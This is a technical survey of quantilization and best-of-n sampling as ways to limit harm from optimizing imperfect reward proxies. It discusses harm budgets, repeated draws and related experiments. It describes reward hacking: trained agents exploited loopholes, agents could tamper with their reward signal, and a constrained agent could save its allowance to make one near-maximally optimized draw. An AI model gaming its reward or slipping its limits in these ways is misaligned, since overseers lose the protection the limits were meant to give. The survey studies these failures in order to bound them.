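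Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, objects to choosing q this way because designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. A table like the one above doesn't help with the first problem, but it helps a little with the second, since people may find it easier to compare a harm with a gain in score than to name an acceptable harm on its own.

Some tasks also set an upper limit on q, because the agent has to perform well enough to be useful. Gillen suggests, as a very rough guide, that a 0.001-quantilizer built on human actions is about as intelligent as one human in 1,000. If a task needs a plan as good as the best in 1,000 human attempts, q has to be around 0.001, and the harm budget has to be at least 1,000 times the base harm. If the designers can't accept that much, no choice of q will work, and they need a safer base distribution or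 a different task.

### The temptation to lower q

In a forum discussion of a variant of quantilization, one commenter worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more. Each small increase would do little extra damage, so they might not realize they had gone too far until it was too late. Another participant agreed but hoped that people would be less inclined to tamper with a calculated q than with one set by hand. Gillen similarly admits that his own method would limit what an agent can do in ways that people will want to get around.

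The temptation to lower q is stronger because the argument for it can be good. The top 1% of the base distribution is the top tenth of its top 10%, so if a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected harm of 1 unit, a 0.01-quantilizer has an expected harm of at most 10 units, whatever the original k was. An operator willing to accept 10 units could safely make the change after measuring the 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm accurately, but a short record without accidents is weak evidence that it is only 1 unit.

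Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans and the ten with the highest scores each cause a crash. A 0.1-quantilizer causes a crash in 1% of its draws. The operator runs it 20 times, sees no crash, halves q, and repeats the process. The chance of a crash per draw doubles each time, to 2% at q = 0.05 and 4% at q = 0.025. About one time in four, the operator gets through all 60 draws without a crash and moves on to q = 0.0125, where the chance is 8%. A rule against lowering q without a better estimate of k would prevent this, although someone would have to enforce it against people who could point to a perfect safety record.

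### How much evidence a small q needs

Medical researchers face a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. They often use the rule of three, which says that if none of n patients had the side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. If the side effect has probability p and patients are independent, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless.

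For a quantilizer, the limit on the harm's probability becomes 3/(nq). To keep that probability to 1% at q = 0.01, the designers need evidence that people cause the harm less than once in 10,000 trials, which takes about 30,000 trials without it. The table gives the number of harm-free trials needed in other cases.

| Highest acceptable probability | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
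| 1% | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 million | 30 million | 300 million |

A trader who makes ten trades a day would need about 12 years to make 30,000. A large firm could make that many in a day, but trades from a single quiet day give little evidence of how the same strategies would do in a panic. The calculation assumes independent trials, and trials that share their circumstances provide less evidence. If the record contains one accident, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the designers would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

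The limit may be far above the true probability when the record is short. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug safety, where regulators require the rule of three for side effects that turn up only after a drug is on sale. The rule can make some of them look more common than they are. Designers with only 300 clean trials have to allow for an accident rate of 1%, even if people are much safer than that, and at q = 0.01 they have no guarantee.

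Designers can check fewer results, though they need just as many trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups of patients, and a quantilizer draws only from one subgroup, the top-scoring plans. In a record of 30,000 trials, the top 1% by score contains 300. If none of those 300 caused the harm, the upper limit on its probability in that group is 3/300, or 1%, the same limit as before. The designers need to score all 30,000 plans but check the results of only 300. Accidents among the other 29,700 don't matter, because a 0.01-quantilizer never draws plans like those. The check is of little use at q = 0.001, where the group has only 30 trials and the limit is 10%.

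Even with a long record, the rule of three limits only how often a harm happens, not how bad it is. If a crash does a million units of harm and the designers can say only that people cause one less than once in 10,000 tries, the base harm could still be as high as 100 units. The record may also miss harms that nobody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. A trading strategy that slowly makes a market more fragile might leave a clean record for years.

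### Using the measured accuracy of the score

Gillen instead proposes basing q on how well the agent predicts true value. The agent learns from plans that people have rated, and predicts a probability distribution over each plan's possible true values rather than a single score. The designers then test these predictions on rated plans kept out of the training data, and work out a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on the average prediction error over the base distribution.

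Gillen measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability density that the agent gave to the true value. This can be negative, so he adds a constant to make it zero or more. By the usual argument, the average error under a quantilizer is then at most 1/q times the adjusted average under the base distribution. The agent chooses the distribution over plans that has the best worst case across all sets of true values that fit this bound. As the predictions improve, the agent can optimize harder.

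The result is often an ordinary quantilizer. But in some of Gillen's examples, the agent also avoids the very highest-ranked plans because its estimates for them are too uncertain. Under Taylor's condition, which limits the average size of the error, the solution is always a quantilizer.

A generalization bound can be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a program for recognizing handwritten digits, when the estimated error was 1.8%. In the example with evenly spread scores, such looseness needn't matter much. With a bound on k nine times too high, the designers would choose q = 0.3, which still guarantees about 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the best choice.

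This method seems closer to estimating k than Gillen's objection to harm budgets suggests. Taylor's k is an average error of the score over the base distribution, as Gillen acknowledges, so the designers could also estimate it from rated examples. Both methods miss any harm that the raters miss. Gillen names this as one of the main unsolved problems, since the training data can only include results that people can evaluate. He adds that the bounds give almost no information about situations that never occur in the data, and that an agent would need very accurate knowledge of people's values before it could safely use a lot of optimization.

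A commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that nearly every method of restraining an agent, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some adversary. Proving that quantilizing has the best worst case therefore doesn't settle which method to use. Designers still have to decide which adversary most resembles the mistakes they expect in the score.

### Choosing a threshold when some rewards are wrong

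Everitt and colleagues derived an optimal threshold for their quantilizing agent, whose reward signal is faulty in some states. The agent settles in a state chosen at random from those whose observed reward is at least the threshold δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper uses q for the largest possible number of faulty states, not for the quantile. Here ε is that number divided by the total number of states.

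The result depends on these assumptions:

- At most a fraction ε of the states give a wrong reward reading.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state it chooses.
- Good states are common. For any level between 0 and 1, the fraction of states with a true reward below that level is no higher than the level itself. For example, at least half the states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

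Suppose that 1% of the states are faulty and the threshold is 0.9. At least 10% of the states pass, so at most a tenth of those are faulty. In the worst case, the faulty ones have a true reward of 0 and the others have a true reward of 0.9. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that knew the true rewards could get at most 1, so the regret, or average reward lost per step, is at most 0.19. With a threshold of 0.8 or 0.95, the same calculation gives a regret of up to 0.24.

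In general, the regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)). Everitt and colleagues show that this bound is lowest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it is 1 − (1 − √ε)². The paper gives the 0.1% case, and the other rows come from its formula.

| Faulty states | Best threshold | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can have regret close to 1, because it may enter a faulty state and never leave.

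When 1% of states are faulty, the best threshold lets in at least a tenth of all states, a quantile of about 0.1. The rule for the best guaranteed value gives a similar answer. If the observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each faulty state overstates its reward by at most 1, k is at most 0.01. The best q is then about 0.14, with a guaranteed value of 0.86. This is higher than the 0.81 from the proof by Everitt and colleagues, mainly because the rule uses the average reward of the good states, whereas the proof uses only the threshold for each of them.

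The assumption that the agent can stay wherever it likes is rarely true outside simple problems, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore define a more general agent that chooses between policies, each of which collects reward from its own separate set of states. Choosing at random among all high-reward policies wouldn't work, because many of them might collect their reward from the same faulty state. The bound for this general agent has the same form but is often much weaker. An agent that spends most of its time traveling between good states gets little reward from each, so only a threshold close to zero may be achievable. Everitt and colleagues also describe the general agent as unsuitable for practical use, since it would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

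How the designers count options matters as much as the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a faulty one. An agent that sometimes acts at random, as many learning programs do, ends up in the faulty state nearly all the time. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states rather than between actions, so it picks the good one half the time. Estimating the faulty fraction by counting actions would therefore give a very different ε than counting states.

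Everitt and colleagues also consider how much reward an agent might have to give up under a suitable threshold. In the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so they reckon that an agent could give up about that much of its observed reward and have many winning strategies to choose from. An agent that can tamper with its own reward signal might have to give up far more, because tampering could score well above any strategy without it. Nobody would know the size of that gap beforehand, and the paper leaves open whether an agent could adjust its threshold as it learned.

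## Repeated draws and the running total of harm

A quantilizer may carry out a task in stages and make a new draw at each checkpoint. For example, a trading agent might draw a new plan every morning. The harm allowance applies to each draw, but the limit for the whole run depends on how the harms of the separate steps combine. (Figures here without a named source are calculations from the definitions, not published results.)

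### When harm adds up

If harm adds up across steps and each step has a base expected harm of k, each draw has an expected harm of at most k/q, and T draws have an expected total of at most T·k/q. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the ceiling for 50 draws is 0.5 units, compared with an expected 0.05 units for people making the same 50 decisions. The ceiling is 10 times the human figure, as it is for a single draw.

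The total still matters to designers who have a fixed budget H for the whole run, because q must then be at least T·k/H. With a budget of 0.5 units, q must be at least 0.1 for 50 draws and 0.2 for 100. At 500 draws q must be 1, which means the agent just copies people, and with more draws even copying them exceeds the budget.

If the harm is a crash, the total is the expected number of crashes. A quantilizer at its ceiling has a 1% chance of a crash on each draw. Over 50 independent draws, the chance of at least one crash is about 39%, compared with 5% for people.

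The ceiling assumes that k is right for the situation the agent has reached, which people may not usually get into. Suppose the agent's earlier draws have left it with much more debt than human traders normally carry. If people in that position cause ten times the usual harm with their next trade, the allowance for the next draw is also ten times as large.

A limit on the expected total also only loosely constrains the chance of a bad run. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) proves that two strategies can have the same distribution of costs at every stage but differ in how often they exceed a total budget. Suppose each of two stages has a 10% chance of costing 1 unit, and the budget is 1 unit. The run goes over budget 1% of the time if the costs are independent, 10% if they always occur together, and never if they can't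 both occur. The expected total is 0.2 units in all three cases.

### When harm depends on the combination

Some harms come from individually harmless steps. Taylor illustrates the difference with two independent games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 0.125.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers of at least 0.875. These pairs make up 1/64 of all possible pairs, so each is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. An agent that makes one joint draw ranks the pairs by total score and picks from the top eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Each of those is only 8 times as likely as under the base distribution.

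If all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875, separate draws do 64 times the base harm and a joint draw does 8 times. The average total score is 1.875 for separate draws, 1.67 for the joint draw and 1 for the base distribution. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from the two games, separate draws also do at most 8 times the base harm, so their higher average score doesn't weaken the guarantee.

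The multiplier for combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Given what has happened so far, each choice is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so a sequence of T choices is at most (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, this bound is ten billion.

Taylor's share-trading example is an extreme case. Every minute, an AI system buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50%. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program, which could be a dangerous AI. The system can make each trade at most twice as likely as it is under the base distribution, but it can make a whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely. A designer who assumed that harm adds up across trades would conclude from the first figure alone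 that the system was at most twice as harmful as random trading.

Taylor points out that quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't lead to this result. If the agent ranks each trade by its own profit, the trades would match the program only by an extraordinary coincidence. The example shows only that assuming harm is additive can be very dangerous.

The result is different if the score counts later results. Suppose a door has a four-digit code, so pressing random digits opens it one time in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that has the code, and ranks each digit by the chance of eventually opening the door, presses the right digit every time. It opens the door 10,000 times as often as random pressing, which is exactly (1/q)^4. If it instead made one joint draw of all four digits from the top tenth of codes, it would open the door one time in 1,000. Many useful agents have to plan ahead, so designers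 can't dismiss this case as easily as the trading one.

Taylor thought separate quantilizing was usually safe, and asked whether some condition on harm might permit it while ruling out the trading disaster. One partial answer is to assume that each harm depends on only a few steps. If the steps are independent and each harm depends on at most two of them, the multiplier at q = 0.1 is at most 100, however long the run. The designers would need some reason to believe this assumption, and it fails in the trading example.

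### The price of safety against combinations

To keep the multiplier for a whole run to at most 10, whatever the combination, designers need (1/q)^T to be at most 10. The smallest permitted q at each step is therefore 10^(−1/T). The table shows how this limit reduces the gain in total score over the base average, assuming that the steps are independent, their scores add up, and the base scores at each step are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

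| Steps | q per step | Base average total | Gain from separate draws | Gain from one joint draw at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 5 | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 50 | 1.14 | 5.1 |

At q = 0.98, the agent rejects only the worst 2% of options at each step and otherwise copies people. Its total gain never exceeds about 1.15 points, even over a million steps. Separate draws at q = 0.1 would gain 45 points over 100 steps, but the multiplier for combinations could reach 10^100.

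The joint draw does better, and its gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. At 100 steps, the gain is still only about 10% of the base total, because good and bad steps mostly average out in a long plan, so few plans are much better than the rest. To gain 10 points over 100 steps, a joint draw would need q ≈ 0.0007, a multiplier of about 1,400. To keep the same gain per step, q must shrink exponentially as the run gets longer.

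*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds the same problem in a simplified model of text generation, where an output's score is the average score of its parts. Picking the best of several complete outputs becomes less efficient as the outputs get longer. In this model, adjusting the parts separately differs from adjusting the whole output at once when developers choose from a limited number of samples, but the two would give the same result if developers could sample exactly from the best distribution under a KL limit.

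### One long plan or several short ones

Developers of language models can similarly choose the best of several complete answers, or choose the best of several versions of each block of text before continuing to the next. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) reports that choosing block by block gives similar rewards with far fewer candidates at each selection. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that the block-by-block method in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete answers. With 4 candidates for each of 15 blocks, there are about a billion combinations.

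The limit on harm grows at the same rate. Picking the best of N samples makes any output at most N times as likely as under the base distribution, so 15 selections can make a complete answer up to N^15 times as likely. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives approximate upper limits on KL divergence for a method that chooses each block of an answer from several candidates. The limits rise from 2.9 with 2 candidates per block to 27.7 with 16. The standard formula for best-of-N sampling gives these figures if an answer has about 15 blocks. A specific answer could then become up to about 33,000 times as likely with 2 candidates per block, and up to about a billion billion times as likely with 16.

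Redrawing at checkpoints does let an agent use new information. Suppose a driver has to choose one of two routes each morning for ten days, and only that morning's traffic report shows which is faster. People don't check the report and choose each route half the time. If a quantilizer draws a fixed list of ten routes beforehand, it picks the faster route half the time on average. A 0.5-quantilizer that draws each morning after the report picks the faster route every day, but the ceiling on harm from a particular sequence of routes rises to 2^10, or 1,024, times the base harm.

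| | One joint draw | A new draw at each of T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling if harm adds up | T·k/q | T·k/q |
| Multiplier if harm depends on combinations | 1/q | (1/q)^T |
| Response to news | Only as the plan provides | At every step |

A long plan can include instructions for responding to new information, such as "check the traffic report and take the faster route". If people sometimes make such plans, one draw is enough. But no plan covers everything, and an agent may learn something at step five of a ten-step plan that makes the remaining steps pointless.

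As a compromise, the agent can follow one plan and redraw only after specified kinds of news. If it may make at most two draws in a run, the multiplier is at most 100 at q = 0.1, or 10 if each draw uses q ≈ 0.32. The designers have to fix the maximum number of draws in advance. The decision to redraw should also depend on what has happened, not on what remains of the plan, because rejecting a plan for its contents is a veto, which raises the bound on the multiplier further.

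### Kosoy's results on decision processes

Kosoy studies an agent that moves between states with rewards and hidden penalties. The setting is a Markov decision process, meaning that the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities for the next state. Harm depends on which states the agent spends its time in, and the harms add up.

The probability cap applies to visits to each state rather than single actions. Suppose people turn left or right with equal probability at each of ten junctions, and a dangerous room lies beyond ten left turns. They reach it on average once in 1,024 trips. If turning left always scores higher, an agent that quantilizes each turn with q = 0.5 reaches the room every time, although no turn is more than twice as likely as it is for people. An agent that may visit each state at most ten times as often as people do reaches the room on at most 1% of trips.

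Experiments in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) support this choice. Penalizing changes in how often an agent visits each state consistently worked better than penalizing changes in its actions. In a simulation of glucose control, policies with similar actions produced very different glucose levels in patients.

Let Z(s) be the fraction of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same fraction for a trusted policy. If k is the trusted policy's average penalty, the best policy maximizes

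average reward − k × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

The reasoning is the same as for a single draw. In the worst case, all the harm is in the state whose share of the agent's time has grown most.

For example, suppose a machine earns 1 point in each step it runs fast and nothing when it runs slow, and it must run slow for at least one step after every fast one. A trusted operator runs it fast 10% of the time. At q = 0.1, an ordinary quantilizer that could choose states freely would always run the machine fast, but in the long run the machine can run fast at most half the time, which is five times as often as the operator runs it fast. With k = 0.01, running it fast half the time guarantees 0.5 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.45 points per step, compared with 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 for copying the operator. With k = 0.2, copying is better, with a guarantee of −0.1 compared with −0.5.

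If the weight on later steps falls by a constant factor each step, Kosoy's best policy, like an ordinary optimal policy, can choose each action from the current state alone. But it may have to choose at random, because taking the same action every time could concentrate its visits in one state and make the largest ratio too high.

Kosoy's first polynomial-time method, for which the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, could approximate such a policy to any desired precision. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then gave an exact method, which solves a linear program. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the fraction of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The solution must satisfy these conditions:

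- The fractions are never negative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the rate at which the agent arrives there, either at the start or from other states.
- The agent spends no time in states the trusted policy never visits.
- For every state, the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus k times that state's ratio.

The program finds the highest guaranteed value that meets these conditions. The probability of taking an action in a given state is then the time spent taking that action there, divided by the total time spent there. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, there are 10,001 unknowns, which standard software can handle. But the designers need to know how actions lead from one state to another and how often the trusted policy visits each state.

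The method covers harm from combinations of actions only if the states record past actions. In the share-trading example, the state would have to include every past trade, and after 100 trades there are about 10^30 possible records. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but no computer could list that many. If designers leave the record out to make the problem manageable, they are again assuming that combinations of trades do no harm.

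### Whether unspent allowance should carry over

When draws are independent, a quantilizer's earlier actions don't affect how it chooses later ones. It doesn't choose more ambitious actions after copying people, or more cautious ones after causing an accident. If the designers want to limit the running total of harm, they need a separate program or person to track it and set q for each draw.

The account should record the selection each draw used, not the harm that followed. If harm adds up across draws, each draw adds k/q to the total, even if nothing went wrong. To limit harm from combinations of draws, the account multiplies the factors 1/q together and keeps the product below a set maximum. Either limit still holds if q changes from step to step in response to what has happened, as long as no possible run exceeds the maximum and, for the additive limit, k is correct at every step. Leaving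 draws out of the account because they caused no accident would break the guarantee, since a draw can be risky without causing one.

Carrying allowance over is useful when some steps matter more than others. Suppose a run has ten steps and a maximum multiplier of 10. If the scores at each step are spread evenly from 0 to 1, dividing the selection equally is best and gains 1.03 points, while using it all on one step gains 0.45. But if the scores at one step range from 0 to 10, using it all there gains 4.5 points, compared with 1.95 for an equal division.

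A quantilizer with a fixed q has no tendency to use up an allowance before it expires, so carrying the unused part forward doesn't reduce waste the way it can in a department's budget. It could even create something like boundary-seeking in the whole system, if the account always lowers q until the remaining allowance is used up.

The larger risk is that the agent saves most of its budget and uses it on a single draw. With k = 0.001 and a budget of 0.5 for 50 draws, an agent that copies people 49 times uses 0.049 and has 0.451 left. It could then make the last draw with q ≈ 0.002. If the harm is a crash, that draw could have a 45% chance of causing one. An even split of the budget would limit each draw to a 1% chance.

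*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar risk for an agent with a limit on its lifetime KL divergence. For a model that chooses one step at a time, the lifetime divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An agent can therefore stay within the limit by diverging very little at most steps and a lot at one.

Cohen and colleagues analyze a base policy that is a learned imitation of trusted people. When something happens for the first time, the imitator's data don't determine how people would respond, so it gives some probability to simple behaviors that they would never choose. An agent could wait for such an event and then switch to a policy with a nearly maximal score, while adding little KL divergence from the base policy. The upper limit on this added divergence depends on how simple the event and the agent's goal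 are to describe, not on how much human behavior the imitator was trained on. More data helps only because the events that are still new become more complicated, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The argument also applies to a quantilizer with a saved allowance, because the proof limits the largest probability ratio as well as the average. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 256 to a dangerous response to some new event, though people would never choose that response. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer would choose it at most 4% of the time. At q ≈ 0.002, the quantilizer would choose it every time if it were the top-scoring plan, because it alone would fill the top q.

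Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though no practical version exists yet. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum q for every draw, however much allowance remains. In the example of 50 draws, a minimum of 0.05 would limit the last draw's chance of causing a crash to 2%, as long as k is still accurate. Designers could also forbid using saved allowance in unfamiliar situations, where they have the least evidence about k.

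A running limit on harm that has already happened requires a record of the total so far. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* explains that a limit on the average total can be written in terms of how often the agent visits each state, as in Kosoy's linear program. A limit on the chance of going over budget requires the state to include the harm so far. If that total could take any whole value from 0 to 1,000, this would multiply the number of states by 1,001. A running limit also counts only harm that somebody has measured, and the last draw before the agent stops can still go far over the budget.

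## What experiments have measured

Few experiments have tested quantilizers directly, and all of them were small. There is more evidence on a close relative, best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the best score. Nearly all of these studies measure how well the agent did at the real task. None of those covered here reports the share of a harm ceiling that the agent used, though two published enough figures to calculate or limit it. (Calculations without a named source are not published results.)

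### Quantilizers in three games

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard tasks. Each had a proxy score for the agent and a true score for judging the result.

| Task | Proxy score | True score | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | How far a hopping robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
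| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The demonstrations came from people playing the games. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and each quantilizer learned only from the top fraction q by proxy score. The reinforcement learners maximized the proxy without demonstrations, and all of them found loopholes. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

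The paper's methods section says the tested values of q ranged from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results figure shows quantilizers at q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. The figure is probably right, because the main positive result is for q = 0.01.

The quantilizers got a higher true score than the reinforcement learners in all three games, but only the one with q = 0.01 in Hopper clearly beat the imitator. The other Hopper quantilizers did about as well as the imitator, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

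This pattern differs from the one the theory predicts. Video Pinball was the only game in which hidden effects could make a result worse but not better, so it was the only one with a guarantee. A shortage of demonstrations may partly explain the difference. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, although a true quantilizer's score never falls as q shrinks. The trained agents apparently didn't reproduce the better play they had learned from, so their results are weak evidence about quantilizing itself.

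Carey points out two sources of error. The demonstrations are only a sample from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer's choices. In Hopper, the program also departed from the definition by using the network's average predicted movement at each joint instead of a random draw. An average can be an action that nobody would take, and the probability cap does not protect against this. For example, if half the drivers steer left around a tree and half steer right, the average goes straight into the tree.

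The paper also plots each agent's hidden harm but doesn't compare it with a ceiling. The comparison would have been easy in Video Pinball, since dividing the imitator's harm, which is an estimate of k, by q gives the ceiling. In the other two games, hidden benefits were possible, so k/q would not have been a valid ceiling.

### A grid with one faulty tile

Everitt and colleagues ran simpler simulations to illustrate their theory. An agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four are goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and one faulty tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. Empty tiles give 0.1. The quantilizing agent picks at random among tiles whose observed reward is at least the threshold δ. They compared this agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and a variant called softmax that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward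 over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of about 0.92, similar to the quantilizing agents, but spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilizing agents' results varied a lot between runs because an agent that settles on one tile gets either 0.9 or nothing.

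All three thresholds let in the same tiles, the goal tiles and the faulty one. The average true reward should therefore be the same for each threshold, at 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile, two of the three averages are far too low to be explained by chance.

These figures also give the share of the bound that the quantilizer used. Observed reward exceeds true reward by 1 on the faulty tile and equals it elsewhere, so the difference between their averages is the hidden harm. If the base distribution picks each of the 25 tiles with equal probability, the base harm is 1/25, or 0.04.

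| Goal tiles | q | Harm allowance | Measured harm at δ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.46, 0.81, 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.34, 0.31, 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18, 0.26, 0.15 |

In theory the share is exactly 1, because the only harmful tile has the highest score. With two and four goal tiles, the measured share averages about 1. Some values are a little higher, which can happen by chance because the allowance limits expected harm, not the average of 100 runs. But with one goal tile and the higher thresholds, the agent did 1.6 and 1.9 times the harm allowed. An exact quantilizer would almost never do this by chance, so the program must have chosen the faulty tile more often than the definition prescribes.

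### The ceiling for best-of-n sampling

The expected harm of best-of-n sampling is at most n times the base harm, but only the very highest-scoring outputs become n times as likely. An output that scores above a fraction u of the base distribution becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely, because the other n − 1 samples all have to score below it.

For example, suppose all the harm comes from the top 5% of outputs by score and is spread evenly among them.

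| n | Ceiling, as a multiple of base harm | Expected harm, as a multiple of base harm | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 50 | 18.5 | 0.37 |
| 512 | 512 | 20 | 0.04 |

At large n, almost every chosen output comes from the top 5%, so the expected harm levels off at 20 times the base harm while the ceiling keeps growing. A low share of the ceiling at large n is therefore not evidence of safety.

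### Quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as n, the number of answers compared, grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the more answers a program compares, the more likely the top score is to be an overestimate.

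Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. This claim is too strong. Suppose that answers are good if they rank in the bottom 60% by score or between the 99.8th and 99.95th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance of choosing a good answer is then 60% at n = 1, 4% at n = 30, 47% at n = 1,000 and 0.7% at n = 10,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, which is the usual worry. Developers who tune n by stopping at the first drop in quality rely on an assumption of this kind.

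The paper proposes a procedure called HedgeTune for finding the best n. The procedure requires the true quality of a sample of answers. The paper also studies soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λU), where U is the score. At λ = 0 this is the same as taking one answer from the model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Soft selection also lowers the bound on expected harm. If scores run from 0 to 1, a candidate's weight is at most e^λ and each of the other n − 1 weights is at least 1, so no output can become more than n × e^λ/(e^λ + n − 1) times as likely as in the base distribution. With n = 75 and λ = 2, this limit is 6.8, compared with 75 for ordinary best-of-n. The limit stays below e^λ however many candidates the program draws.

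In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and deliberately made the proxy wrong for the highest-scoring answers. Even when only the top 5% had wrong scores, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Small reward models, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, gave the proxy scores, and a larger reward model stood in for true quality. When quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, soft selection could reach the peak without going past it. When the proxy disagreed with true quality throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. Because the larger model was the standard for true quality, any mistakes it shared with the small models would not show up.

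### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's predictions are worse for unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the prediction error from each answer's score, then pick the answer with the highest remaining score.

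The tests used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to n = 512 answers per question. The network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
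| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The text describes the improvement there as steady, but the table shows a small drop from the peak. On the two harder sets, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar-looking answer.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that lacked the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first in its own group. It would presumably lower the score of an unusual but harmless answer too.

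The penalty changes only the ranking, so the bound of n times the base harm is the same with or without it. That bound is uninformative for harms as common as a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the best accuracy at any n was 79.3%, so at least 20.7% of single answers were wrong, and the bound on the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 100% from n = 5 upward. Measuring how much of the bound is used would require a rarer failure, with a base probability well below 1/n.

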